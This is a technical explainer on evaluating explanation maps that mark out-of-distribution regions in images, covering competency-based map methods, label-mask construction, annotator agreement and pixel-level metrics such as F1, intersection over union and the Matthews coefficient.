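# Metrics for evaluating explanation methods that flag out-of-distribution inputs

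## Maps that mark unfamiliar parts of an input

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. An image classifier trained on labelled pictures assigns every new picture to one of a fixed set of classes, even if it shows something that was never in the training data, and it may do so with great confidence. In *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hornauer and Belagiannis (2022) give two main reasons for not yet trusting deep networks in safety-critical work: the networks make confident mistakes on OOD inputs, and they don't explain their decisions.

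The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) distinguishes two ways that inputs can differ from the training data: semantic shift, in which new classes appear, and covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but the classes stay the same. For a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs, a photograph of a zebra is a semantic shift and a pencil drawing of a cat is a covariate shift.

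Research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection has mostly dealt with whether an input as a whole is unfamiliar, rather than which part makes it so. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a typical detector as one that reduces the evidence about an input to a single number and compares it with a threshold. The number may come from the classifier's confidence or from another network's error in reproducing the input. According to *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026), work on object detection applies such scores to each detected object. These scores don't cover anything the object detector missed.

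Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image*, argue that a system has few ways to respond to an input if it can detect only that the input is OOD. For example, a rover can stop when it detects that its camera image is unfamiliar, but if it can also locate the unfamiliar object in the image, it may be able to drive around it.

A single score for a whole input can also miss an unfamiliar part. *Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026) includes a picture that two existing scores rated as in-distribution because enough of it looked familiar, while the paper's own method flagged it. Other inputs are unfamiliar as a whole but have no unfamiliar part. In *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, Pohland and Tomlin (2025) consider six causes of low confidence in a classifier, and only one of them,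 an unfamiliar object or class, is confined to a particular region. The other five (brightness, contrast, saturation, noise and pixelation) affect the whole image, so a map of regions does little to explain them.

### Two kinds of map

Here, a map gives a score to each pixel of an image, or to each feature in other kinds of data. Most explanation methods for image classifiers produce prediction saliency maps, which score each pixel by how much it contributed to the model's prediction. An unfamiliarity map instead scores each pixel by how much it makes the input unfamiliar to the model.

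A classifier that has learned to identify types of lunar terrain from pictures of an empty moon might label a new picture "smooth terrain" when it shows a smooth plain with an astronaut near the left edge. A good prediction saliency map should give high scores to the plain, which is the reason for the label, while a good unfamiliarity map should give them to the astronaut. Neither map can replace the other, because the astronaut may have had no influence on the label, which may even be correct.

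### The competency score

Four of the five methods that Pohland and Tomlin tested build their maps from a competency score for the whole picture. The idea comes from Rajendran and LeVine's *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation* (2019), which proposed competence as a generalisation of classifier confidence. Their estimate covers uncertainty from noisy or overlapping data, from the model's shortcomings and from a mismatch between training data and new inputs.

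For a picture X, competency is the probability that the class the model predicts is the true one. Let D stand for the event that X comes from the same distribution as the training pictures. A correct prediction can then come about on a familiar picture or, by luck or robustness, on an unfamiliar one:

C(X) = P(correct | X, D) · P(D | X) + P(correct | X, not D) · P(not D | X)

The training data offer no good way to estimate how often the model is right on pictures unlike them. Pohland and Tomlin therefore count only the correct predictions on familiar pictures. The omitted term cannot be negative, so what remains is a lower bound:

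C(X) ≥ P(correct | X, D) · P(D | X)

If "smooth terrain" would be right with probability 0.95 on a familiar picture, and this picture is familiar with probability 0.2, the bound is 0.19.

Both factors must be estimated. For the class probability, Pohland and Tomlin fit a calibrated classifier, such as a logistic regression, and use its probability for the predicted class. For the probability of familiarity, they model the training data as a mixture of Gaussian distributions and measure how far the picture's feature vector (the classifier's internal summary of the picture) lies from each class. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes the spread of the data into account, and another logistic regression turns these distances into a probability. The competency score is the product of the two estimates. Although the score is derived as a lower bound on the true probability of a correct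 prediction, it can exceed that probability because of errors in the estimates.

The product can also be low either because a picture is unlike the training data or because it is an ordinary picture on the border between two classes. A map built from this score may then mark pixels that make the class ambiguous, and an evaluator who has labelled only unfamiliar things will count those pixels as mistakes. Pohland and Tomlin suggest separating the sources of uncertainty as future work.

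### Five ways to make the map

When the competency score falls below a threshold, the next step is to find the regions responsible. Four of the five methods work on segments, which are patches of neighbouring pixels. Pohland and Tomlin obtain these with a standard algorithm by Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher, which is fast and needs no training on the data. But the four methods compute one value per segment, so a badly drawn segment spoils the map even if the rest of the method works well. Pohland and Tomlin report that the algorithm often produced strange results on two of their three test sets.

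Image cropping does not require segmentation. Pohland and Tomlin lay a grid over the image, crop the image around each cell and compute a competency score for each crop. Lower scores give higher values on the map. However, a crop showing only lunar soil may be unlike any whole training image even if the soil itself is familiar, and in their tests cropping often marked familiar ground as unfamiliar. *Not All Layers Are Equal* uses a related but more refined method that averages the scores of heavily overlapping crops.

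Segment masking keeps one segment of the image visible and hides the rest with a filler. A low competency score for the masked image gives that segment a high value on the map. Pohland and Tomlin tried blur, noise, constant values and random values as fillers and kept whichever performed best.

Pixel perturbation covers one segment with filler and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. If covering the astronaut raises the score, the astronaut was lowering it, so that segment gets a high value. The method may do worse when the picture contains two astronauts, because covering one leaves the other visible.

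Competency gradients don't require altered copies of the image. The competency score is a differentiable function of the pixel values, so the method can calculate how fast the score changes with each pixel and average these derivatives over each segment. A large average means that the score depends heavily on the segment. Derivatives describe only small changes, so they may not show how the score would respond to a large one, such as replacing an astronaut with bare ground.

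To compute reconstruction loss, Pohland and Tomlin blank out one segment of an image at a time. An autoencoder, a network that rebuilds a picture from a compressed version of it, fills the gap from the feature vector that the classifier uses for its prediction. The difference between the original and rebuilt pixels is the segment's value on the map, and the competency score is not used. The method assumes that poor reconstruction reflects unfamiliarity, but a familiar texture could also be reconstructed poorly if it is intricate. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) applies the same principle outside images, using the reconstruction error of each input feature to explain a model's uncertainty.

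Pohland and Tomlin consider reconstruction loss and competency gradients their two most successful methods. They find reconstruction loss the more reliable guide to what is unfamiliar to the classifier, while competency gradients show more directly which pixels the competency score depends on. Of the two, only reconstruction loss strictly produces an unfamiliarity map, although they evaluate all five methods as unfamiliarity maps. The methods also differ greatly in speed, which matters if a robot is to use the map while moving. On the traffic-sign pictures, cropping took about 24 seconds per image on average and reconstruction loss about a tenth of a second.

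In *PaRCE*, Pohland and Tomlin (2024) later built reconstruction error into the competency score itself. They compared the resulting region maps with seven methods from anomaly localization, a related field concerned with finding abnormal pixels in images, for example in industrial inspection.

### Three test sets

To test the five methods, Pohland and Tomlin needed pictures in which they knew which regions were unfamiliar. They used three sets, each with a different kind of unfamiliar region.

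| Test set | Training pictures | Added in the test pictures | What the map should mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar simulation | Lunar surface, sky and shadows | Astronauts and human-made structures | The new objects |
| German speed-limit signs | Limits of 30 km/h and higher | Signs for 20 km/h | The digit 2 |
| Outdoor park | Forested and grassy areas | The surroundings of the park's pavilion | The unexplored area |

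The lunar pictures come from an environment that the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built in the Gazebo robot simulator. They are the easiest of the three because they contain few elements and divide cleanly into segments. The astronauts don't introduce a new terrain type, so the shift is closer to what the survey calls covariate shift than to semantic shift.

The traffic signs are a clear case of semantic shift because the classifier has classes for seven speed limits from 30 to 120 km/h but none for 20. Pohland and Tomlin count only the 2 as unfamiliar, since the 0, the rest of the sign and the background all have counterparts in the training data. They concede that this may not match what is unfamiliar to the classifier, because a 2 looks much like a 3 and parts of the background may be less familiar to it than the 2. A method that marks the background might therefore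 correctly identify what is unfamiliar to the classifier and still score lower.

In the park, the unfamiliar region contains many things, some of them fairly familiar. The gravel near the pavilion, for example, resembles the dirt and short grass in the training pictures, and Pohland and Tomlin found that even the better methods tended to give it low values.

The signs are a weak test of whether a method detects unfamiliarity, because the unfamiliar part is also the part to be classified. A map of what mattered to the prediction may highlight the digit that makes a 20 sign unfamiliar simply because a classifier should look there to read the limit. Pohland and Tomlin ran ten established prediction saliency methods on all three sets and concluded that they are not suited to marking unfamiliar regions. On the lunar and park pictures, all ten had lower overall accuracy (the share of pixels labelled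 correctly) than competency gradients and reconstruction loss. On the signs, however, one of the ten, LayerCAM, had higher overall accuracy than four of the five new methods.

### Related approaches

Hornauer and Belagiannis use a single heatmap both to decide whether a picture is OOD and to show which parts are unfamiliar. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a decoder, a network that turns the classifier's features and predicted class into an image-sized map. For familiar pictures, the decoder learns to return zero everywhere. For OOD pictures, its target is the pixel-by-pixel difference from the training picture of the predicted class with the most similar classifier features. The average strength of the decoder's response is the OOD score for the whole picture.

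Unlike the methods of Pohland and Tomlin, the approach needs OOD images for training. It also treats unfamiliarity differently. If a familiar object is in a different position than in the closest training image, the decoder learns to reproduce the resulting difference.

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, describe uncertainty attribution as the counterpart of ordinary feature attribution. It scores each input feature by its contribution to the uncertainty of the prediction instead of to the prediction itself. Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, measure uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several classes and zero when it puts everything on one. Their example map for a picture from a cats-and-dogs data set traces the uncertainty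 to a leash and a human hand.

An uncertainty map often resembles an unfamiliarity map, but the two can differ. A smudged digit that could be a 3 or an 8 raises the entropy even though it contains nothing new, while a new object, such as an astronaut, doesn't raise it if the classifier ignores the object. The two kinds of map are also evaluated differently. Perez and colleagues had no reference for where the uncertainty was, so they hid or revealed pixels in order of their scores and measured how the entropy changed. Schiller and colleagues find that most studies in the field rely on similar tests, but with different proxy tasks and metrics.

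### From looking at maps to scoring them

Papers usually present these maps by printing a few beside the original images. Hornauer and Belagiannis compare their OOD detection with earlier methods quantitatively but offer the heatmaps as illustrations. Pohland and Tomlin also print examples, with the regions most associated with low competency in red, and consider them useful for judging whether a person could understand the output.

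They also warn that comparing maps by eye alone may mislead, and their results support this. On the lunar pictures, segment masking did well in some cases but reversed the order in others, giving low values to many regions that contained unfamiliar objects. Three selected examples could therefore make it look excellent or useless. A viewer who knows that the astronaut is the new element will also tend to be satisfied when the astronaut turns red, and may hardly notice the red patches on the soil behind. On the park pictures, competency gradients and reconstruction loss were hard to rank by eye. Counting pixels showed that the gradients found slightly more of the unfamiliar ones, while reconstruction loss wrongly marked fewer of the familiar ones.

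Pohland and Tomlin hand-marked the regions of each test image that showed something absent from the training data, then measured, pixel by pixel, how well each method's output agreed with those marks.

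## Labelling which regions are unfamiliar

A label mask marks each pixel in an image as either familiar or unfamiliar. The unfamiliar pixels are the positive class, which is the class a method should find. A method can score badly because its map is wrong or because the mask is wrong, and an evaluator can't tell which from the score alone.

### Writing the rule and marking the pixels

Labelling begins with a list of what the training data contained, because anything absent from the data can only be identified against that list. For the lunar pictures, the list is just surface, sky and shadows. Street scenes need more care. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019), by Blum and colleagues, tests models that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene, and measures how well their uncertainty picks out objects that belong to none of the classes. Some of its pictures come from a dataset of road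 hazards. According to the survey *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), the benchmark leaves out the sequences in which the hazard is a bicycle or a child, because both fit classes in Cityscapes, the street-scene dataset on which it builds. They are therefore not unfamiliar to a model trained on Cityscapes, even though they are hazards.

The next step is to write a rule for what counts as unfamiliar. Pohland and Tomlin looked for features absent from the training set, which works well for an astronaut on the moon. But a "feature" could be an object, a material, a shape or a place, and the mask depends on which is meant. The training pictures contained shadows, so the astronaut's shadow is familiar as a material but unfamiliar as a shape. In the park example, Pohland and Tomlin described the unfamiliar region as a place, the area around the pavilion. Taken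 literally, that makes a tree beside the pavilion unfamiliar, even though the training pictures showed a forest. A good rule covers such cases before labelling starts and includes one example that counts as unfamiliar and one that doesn't.

Annotators then mark the pixels, preferably before seeing any method's map. Outlines take longer to draw than rectangles but make a fairer test. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) collects eight datasets for testing prediction saliency maps, and one of them, of luggage X-rays, has only rectangles. A thin object lying diagonally across its rectangle may fill a seventh of the area, so a method that traced the object perfectly would seem to miss six-sevenths of the target.

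Some pixels, such as the gravel near the pavilion, remain doubtful under any rule. An evaluator can give them a third value, "ignore", and leave them out of all counts. This makes the test easier, so the evaluator should report the share of ignored pixels. The evaluator should also compute the scores twice more, once with the doubtful pixels labelled unfamiliar and once with them labelled familiar. If the ranking of the methods changes, it depends on how the doubtful pixels are labelled.

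### Agreement between annotators

At least two people should label the same images independently so that the evaluator can measure how far they agree. The share of pixels on which they agree is a misleading measure when the unfamiliar region is small. For example, if two annotators each mark 200 pixels in a 10,000-pixel image and 150 of those pixels are the same, they disagree on only 100 pixels. They therefore agree on 99 per cent of the image, but nearly all of that agreement is on background that neither was likely to mark.

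Intersection over union leaves out this background. It divides the number of pixels that both annotators marked by the number that at least one marked, which here gives 150/250, or 0.6. Cohen's kappa instead corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Two people who each marked 2 per cent of the pixels at random would agree on 96.08 per cent of them, so kappa is (0.99 − 0.9608)/(1 − 0.9608), or about 0.74. Both measures equal 1 for perfect agreement.

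Low agreement between annotators limits what a comparison of methods can show. If two annotators' masks agree at only 0.6, and two methods score 0.62 and 0.58 against one of those masks, scoring against the other mask could easily reverse the methods' order.

The evaluator also needs a way to combine several masks into one. For a set of lung scans, Zhang and colleagues used the marks of up to four radiologists and accepted a nodule if at least half of them agreed on it. For their pancreas scans, a medical student drew the outlines and a radiologist reviewed and refined them. This takes less expert time, but it doesn't produce two independent masks to compare, because the radiologist started from the student's outline.

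Pohland and Tomlin don't report the number of annotators, a rule for drawing region borders, or a measure of agreement between annotators. Without these details, readers can't tell how much of the small difference between competency gradients and reconstruction loss on the park pictures is due to the labelling.

### Borders and tolerance margins

Annotators who agree on what is unfamiliar can still draw its edge in different places. This matters most for small objects. If someone draws the outline of a 20-by-20-pixel object one pixel too wide on every side, the marked area grows by 21 per cent, from 400 to 484 pixels. For a 200-by-200-pixel object, the same mistake adds about 2 per cent. Many evaluators therefore allow a tolerance margin, a band around the object in which a flag doesn't count as an error.

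Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, used margins of very different widths within one benchmark. They tested prediction saliency maps, not unfamiliarity maps, on brain scans from about 45,000 people. In the simplest tasks, a model predicted one property of one brain structure, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus, and the label mask was that structure's outline in an anatomical atlas. They enlarged the mask by 2 cm and counted a point as a false positive only if it lay outside the enlarged mask and its value exceeded the 99th percentile of the values inside it.

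Siegel and colleagues based this margin on an experiment in which they blanked out the structure and a margin around it, then trained new models on what was left. For the pallidum, a structure deep in the brain, the share of variance the model explained fell from 0.74 to zero. If the rest of the brain holds no usable information, a high value there must be an error of the explanation method. The evidence is weaker for the brain stem, because models trained without it still explained 0.31 of the variance. The paper also gives the width of the blanked-out margin as 20 mm in one passage and 2 mm in another. If 2 mm is right, the area between 2 mm and 20 mm was uninformative too, and the benchmark left out errors that it could have counted.

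Another score measures the share of a map's total value that falls inside the mask. For this score, they enlarged the mask by only 2 mm, because the edge of a structure may carry information about its shape or volume. They added no margin for lesions in the brain's white matter, which show up mainly as local changes in brightness and don't have well-defined boundaries.

A margin of 2 cm is generous. Around a ball-shaped structure with a radius of 1 cm, it produces a mask with 27 times the structure's volume, and a map that spreads its values across the whole mask has no false positives. This suited Siegel and colleagues, who wanted to penalise only clearly spurious values, but the margin would be too wide for a rover that has to steer between an astronaut and a rock. The width should depend on how large an error the user can tolerate, and the evaluator should set it before looking at any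 results.

If the evaluator uses an enlarged mask for every count, a method that marks the astronaut exactly will seem to miss the band around it. The evaluator can avoid this by treating the band as an ignore zone, where pixels count as neither hits nor errors.

### Sources of labels and what they cost

Unfamiliar regions can be marked by hand on any picture without altering it, but this takes a lot of labour, which Zhang and colleagues call prohibitive. In their set of 5,000 natural and urban scenes, 3,052 images have human annotations. For three of their eight datasets, they used ready-made outlines of the foreground object instead. Such an outline correctly labels the unfamiliar region only if the whole object is unfamiliar.

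Pasting a foreign object into a familiar picture produces the mask automatically, since the evaluator knows which pixels changed. For Fishyscapes Static, one part of the benchmark, Blum and colleagues pasted objects onto Cityscapes images, including versions with artificial fog. The objects for the pasted sets come from the web or from Pascal VOC, a general collection of labelled photographs. Pascal VOC includes cars, buses and people, so anyone using it for street scenes must first remove any classes the model was trained on. Pasting takes little work, so the test can also change over time. Another part, Fishyscapes Web, receives new objects from the web every three months, which shows whether a method overfits to the objects in the other parts.

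However, a pasted object may carry traces of the editing, such as a hard outline, light from the wrong side, the sharpness and grain of a different camera, or a missing shadow. Any of these can make its pixels unlike the training data. A method that responds to these traces may mark the object's edge or, if it averages over segments, the whole object. It would then score well without responding to the object itself, and could miss a real hazard without them. Siegel and colleagues chose not to insert artificial lesions into their scans partly for this reason.

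Evaluators can check whether a method is responding to the pasting by cutting a car out of one street scene and pasting it into another in the same way as the foreign objects. If the method flags the car as strongly as it flags a pasted dog, it is probably responding to the pasting. Evaluators can also test the method on the hazard pictures in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, which come from the same camera setup as Cityscapes and show objects that were really on the road. A method that does much better on pasted objects than on these may be responding to the pasting too, although the two groups may also differ in the kind and size of their objects.

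Holding out a class means leaving it out of the training data and using its images for the test, as in the speed-limit set. The images need no editing, so they contain no seams. But the class label only identifies the image as new, so someone still has to mark the unfamiliar pixels unless the dataset already has outlines. The evaluator must also train a model without the class and search the remaining training images for stray examples, such as a dog in the background of a picture labelled "truck" when dogs are held out.

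For data without visible objects, such as tables of measurements, an evaluator can add known noise to chosen features. Suppose that a model predicts house prices from twenty features. If the evaluator adds strong noise to the floor area in the test data only, floor area can be labelled as the altered feature without any hand-labelling. If the noise is also in the training data, it isn't new to the model. The model can learn that prices are harder to predict when floor area is noisy. The label then marks a source of uncertainty, so it is better for testing uncertainty maps than unfamiliarity maps.

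Labels that mark the features changed by noise can still be disputed. For example, noise may change the floor area of a one-room house to 300 square metres. That floor area and a single room may each be common in the training data, while the combination is not. An explanation map that marks the number of rooms disagrees with the label, which marks the floor area, but the map isn't obviously wrong.

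### The digit 2 on the speed-limit sign

Labelling only the digit 2 as unfamiliar on the 20 km/h signs makes sense in that the 2 distinguishes them from the 30 km/h signs. It fits less well with Pohland and Tomlin's rule about features absent from the training set. The classifier has a class for 120 km/h, so its training pictures presumably contained the digit 2, but none had it as the first digit. The label fits the rule only if a familiar shape in a new position counts as a new feature.

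Even if we ignore the 120 signs, much of the digit is familiar. The top of a 2 curves like the top of a 3, and the two digits differ mostly in the lower half, where the 2 has a diagonal stroke and a flat base. A mask of only those strokes would also be defensible, but a method that marked only them would miss much of the official target.

The background causes a more serious problem. Suppose the 2 covers 300 pixels and an odd patch of background covers another 500. Replacing the patch with ordinary background would return the competency score to normal, while changing the 2 to a 3 would hardly affect it. A method that marks exactly the patch has therefore correctly identified what lowers the score. But the mask labels only the 2 as unfamiliar, so the method is judged to have missed all 300 unfamiliar pixels and wrongly flagged 500 familiar ones. A method that marks the left-hand digit on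 every sign, whatever the model does, gets a perfect result.

Something similar may have happened in the actual test. Pohland and Tomlin observed that competency gradients often gave higher values to the 0 than to the 2. This is a mistake when judged against the mask, and it may be a real one. But the competency score may have depended more on the 0, in which case the gradients reflected the score correctly. Comparing the gradients with the mask can't show which explanation is correct, so the low scores on this set need careful interpretation.

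### Absent from the data or unfamiliar to the model

The sign illustrates a general objection to label masks. A mask marks the parts of a picture that are absent from the training data, but a map computed from a classifier depends on the classifier's internal features, which may not differ from those of the training data in the same places.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's features won't, in general, separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, because the classifier only has to learn what separates its own classes. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats'. Mahalanobis distance, which is also part of Pohland and Tomlin's competency score, reached an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen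 unfamiliar image receives a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing would give 0.5.

Li and colleagues tested how well any method could do with such features. They took four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fitted a simple linear classifier to the networks' features for both familiar and new images. A real detector never has that information about new images in advance, yet the linear classifier still could not clearly separate the two groups on the harder test sets. Li and colleagues also criticize detectors that rely on a network's confidence in its label, because uncertainty about the label is different from unfamiliarity.

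Li and colleagues count an overlooked dog as a detector failure, because the dog is new regardless of what the network computes. Someone testing an explanation method could count the same case as a success, because a map that leaves the dog unmarked describes the network accurately if the network's features contain nothing unusual. The same mask therefore can't be used to evaluate both the detector and the explanation method.

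Reconstruction loss may avoid part of this problem because it compares the rebuilt image with the original pixels. If the classifier's features for a 2 are nearly the same as for a 3, the autoencoder may rebuild the 2 as something like a 3, and the map will show the strokes that differ.

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) raise a similar objection about saliency maps that explain predictions, in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*. A common test checks whether the map highlights the region a person would expect, such as the bat in a picture labelled "baseball bat". But the model may have learned to recognise bats from the presence of a hitter and a glove. A correct map would highlight the hitter and glove, and an evaluator comparing it with a mask of the bat would mark it wrong. People use saliency maps partly to discover such unexpected cues, so the test is least reliable when the maps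 would be most useful.

Kim and colleagues responded by controlling what the model learned. They drew small pictures containing a letter and two boxes, and labelled them by a fixed rule, such as "positive if both boxes are present". After training a network on them, they confirmed that it followed the rule by testing it on pictures that differed in a single element. They therefore knew which objects a correct map should highlight. Ten leading methods did reasonably well on average when the rule involved one object, but when it involved several, none met the standard of an intersection over union above 0.5, which Kim and colleagues consider lenient.

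Siegel and colleagues dealt with the same ambiguity in real scans. A model that predicts the volume of the hippocampus might rely on the correlated size of the ventricles, so a map that marks the ventricles could be either faithful or mistaken. They therefore statistically removed from each measurement whatever it shared with the rest of the brain, until the structure itself was almost the only source of information. Both solutions depend on choosing what the model has to predict. They don't carry over easily to unfamiliarity, because classifiers aren't trained to treat a particular object as unfamiliar.

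The reply to the objection is that an operator may care about the object regardless of which regions are unfamiliar to the model. A rover must not hit an astronaut, and knowing that an odd patch of soil had more effect on the competency score does not help it avoid one. Seen this way, the map is a novelty detector that uses a classifier's internals, and the mask is the right standard for it. If the classifier can't tell dogs from cats, the operator should take a low score against the mask as a reason to find another detector.

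This reply is convincing for the lunar pictures and mostly so for the park, where the labelled region is something that a vehicle may have to avoid. It is weaker for the signs, because a car that comes to a 20 sign needs a warning that it may have misread the limit, and a map of the unfamiliar strokes adds little to that warning. The reply also does not help a developer who wants to know why the competency score fell and which pictures to add to the training set. If the background is the cause, a developer who relies on a map that marks the digit will collect the wrong pictures, even if the map agrees closely with the mask. To find the cause, the evaluator has to change the marked pixels, or the model itself, and see what happens.

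## Counting correct and incorrect flags

Once an evaluator has a label mask and a cut-off, every pixel belongs to one of four groups. An unfamiliar pixel is a true positive (TP) if the map flags it and a false negative (FN) if the map does not. A familiar pixel is a false positive (FP) if the map flags it and a true negative (TN) if the map does not.

Suppose a lunar picture has 10,000 pixels, 400 of which show an astronaut. The map flags 700 pixels, and 280 of those are on the astronaut. The other counts follow by subtraction:

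| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 280 (TP) | 120 (FN) | 400 |
| Familiar | 420 (FP) | 9,180 (TN) | 9,600 |
| Total | 700 | 9,300 | 10,000 |

### Rates and predictive values

The usual measures divide these counts by different totals, so each answers a different question.

| Measure | Formula | Example | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 70.0% | How much of what is unfamiliar does the map flag? |
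| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (TP + FN) | 30.0% | How much of what is unfamiliar does it miss? |
| True negative rate (TNR) | TN / (TN + FP) | 95.6% | How much of what is familiar does it leave alone? |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (TN + FP) | 4.4% | How much of what is familiar does it flag? |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 40.0% | If a pixel has a flag, how likely is it to be unfamiliar? |
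| Negative predictive value (NPV) | TN / (TN + FN) | 98.7% | If a pixel has no flag, how likely is it to be familiar? |
| Overall accuracy | (TP + TN) / all pixels | 94.6% | How many pixels does the map get right? |

TPR and FNR sum to one because each of the 400 unfamiliar pixels is either flagged or missed. TNR and FPR likewise sum to one over the familiar pixels, so a paper needs to report only one measure from each pair. PPV and NPV don't form such a pair, because PPV is calculated from the flagged pixels and NPV from the unflagged ones.

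The false positive rate is the share of familiar pixels that are flagged, and it is easy to mistake for the share of flags that are wrong. Here, 420 of the 9,600 familiar pixels are flagged, a rate of 4.4 per cent, but those 420 make up 60 per cent of the 700 flags. When the unfamiliar region is small, incorrect flags can outnumber correct ones even at a low false positive rate.

Background pixels inflate overall accuracy, just as they inflate the raw agreement between two annotators. A map that flagged nothing would classify 96 per cent of the pixels correctly.

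### Single scores built from the counts

Evaluators who want to rank methods often combine the counts into one score. Balanced accuracy is the average of TPR and TNR:

Balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2 = (70.0% + 95.6%) / 2 = 82.8%

In an image with 400 unfamiliar pixels and 9,600 familiar ones, balanced accuracy gives the two groups equal total weight, which can change how methods rank. On the lunar pictures, Pohland and Tomlin report higher overall accuracy for segment masking (84.0 per cent) than for competency gradients (82.2 per cent). But masking found only 33.1 per cent of the unfamiliar pixels, while the gradients found 51.3 per cent. Averaging the published true positive and true negative rates reverses the ranking, with a balanced accuracy of 69.5 per cent for the gradients and 63.0 per cent for masking.

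Balanced accuracy does not measure what fraction of the flags are wrong. Suppose a second map of the example picture flags 1,800 pixels, including 360 of the astronaut's 400. Four out of five of its flags wrongly mark familiar pixels, but its TPR is 90 per cent and its TNR 85 per cent, so its balanced accuracy is 87.5 per cent, higher than the first map's.

The F1 score takes wrong flags into account. It is the harmonic mean of PPV and TPR, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two values:

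F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 560 / 1,100 = 50.9%

For the second map, F1 is only 32.7 per cent. Intersection over union, which the evaluator may already have used to compare two annotators, can also compare the map with the mask:

Intersection over union = TP / (TP + FP + FN) = 280 / 820 = 34.1%

Either score can be calculated from the other because both use the same three counts, and intersection over union equals F1 / (2 − F1). They therefore always rank methods the same way when each method has a single set of counts, and reporting both adds no information. Their scales differ, so the standard of 0.5 that Kim and colleagues set for intersection over union corresponds to an F1 of about 0.67.

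Neither F1 nor intersection over union uses the true negatives. If the evaluator crops the picture to 1,000 pixels around the astronaut, removing only background that the map had not flagged, TP, FP and FN don't change, so F1 stays at 50.9 per cent and intersection over union at 34.1 per cent. But only 600 familiar pixels remain, and the map flags 420 of them, or 70 per cent. It also flags 70 per cent of the unfamiliar pixels, so within the crop its flags carry no information about where the astronaut is.

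The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts. It is the ordinary correlation between the mask and the flags when each is written as a column of ones and zeros:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

For the example, the coefficient is 2,520,000 / 4,999,840, or about 0.50. A perfect map gets 1, a map unrelated to the mask gets 0, and a map that flags exactly the wrong pixels gets −1. In the cropped picture, the coefficient falls to 0. The second map gets 0.38, lower than the first, because most of its flags are wrong.

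The MCC doesn't show which kind of error a map makes. Suppose a picture has 700 unfamiliar pixels and a map flags 400, again 280 of them correctly. This swaps the numbers of false positives and false negatives but leaves the MCC at 0.50 and doesn't change accuracy, F1 or intersection over union. Yet this map misses 60 per cent of the unfamiliar pixels, whereas the original missed 30 per cent. Evaluating a map that a rover relies on to avoid astronauts therefore requires the TPR as well.

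### Which class is positive

All the formulas depend on which class is called positive. Pohland and Tomlin treat unfamiliar pixels as positive, but much of the literature on detecting whole OOD inputs, including *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), treats in-distribution inputs as positive. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025), which proposes a way to test OOD detectors by cross-validation, instead treats OOD inputs as positive.

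If familiar pixels are the positive class in the lunar example, the 9,180 pixels that the map correctly left unflagged become true positives, and the 280 correctly flagged pixels become true negatives. The 120 missed pixels become false positives because the map incorrectly classified them as familiar, and the 420 wrongly flagged pixels become false negatives.

| Measure | Unfamiliar is positive | Familiar is positive |
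|---|---|---|
| TPR | 70.0% | 95.6% |
| TNR | 95.6% | 70.0% |
| FPR | 4.4% | 30.0% |
| PPV | 40.0% | 98.7% |
| NPV | 98.7% | 40.0% |
| F1 | 50.9% | 97.1% |
| Intersection over union | 34.1% | 94.4% |

Swapping the positive and negative classes swaps TPR with TNR and PPV with NPV. Overall accuracy, balanced accuracy and the Matthews coefficient stay the same because they treat the two classes symmetrically. In the lunar example, F1 nearly doubles, although the map hasn't changed. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of OOD benchmarks for medical images, replaces accuracy with F1 to assess models better when the classes are unequal in size. In the lunar example, this helps only if the rare class is positive, because with familiar pixels as positive, F1 is even higher than the accuracy of 94.6 per cent.

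The same problem affects FPR95, a popular score that gives the false positive rate at the cut-off where the true positive rate is 95 per cent. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) sets the cut-off so that the detector accepts 95 per cent of familiar inputs, then reports the share of OOD inputs that it also accepts. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) defines the score the same way, but notes that other studies choose the cut-off that catches 95 per cent of OOD inputs and report the share of familiar inputs rejected.

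These are different quantities. The example map leaves 95.6 per cent of the familiar pixels unflagged and misses 30 per cent of the astronaut, so its FPR95 under the first definition is at most 30 per cent. Under the second definition, the evaluator would have to lower the cut-off until the map flagged 380 of the astronaut's pixels. The false positive rate would then be at least 4.4 per cent, but the four counts don't show how much higher.

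A paper's stated positive class doesn't always apply to every score it reports. *OpenMIBOOD* treats OOD inputs as positive, yet measures FPR95 at the point where the detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of in-distribution data. Readers therefore need to check the definition of each score.

The positive class can also include more than unfamiliar inputs. When Pohland and Tomlin evaluate whole-picture scores in *PaRCE*, they count a true positive when a picture that is either OOD or misclassified is correctly identified. The positives can therefore include familiar pictures that the classifier gets wrong, so this TPR measures something different from the TPR of an unfamiliarity map.

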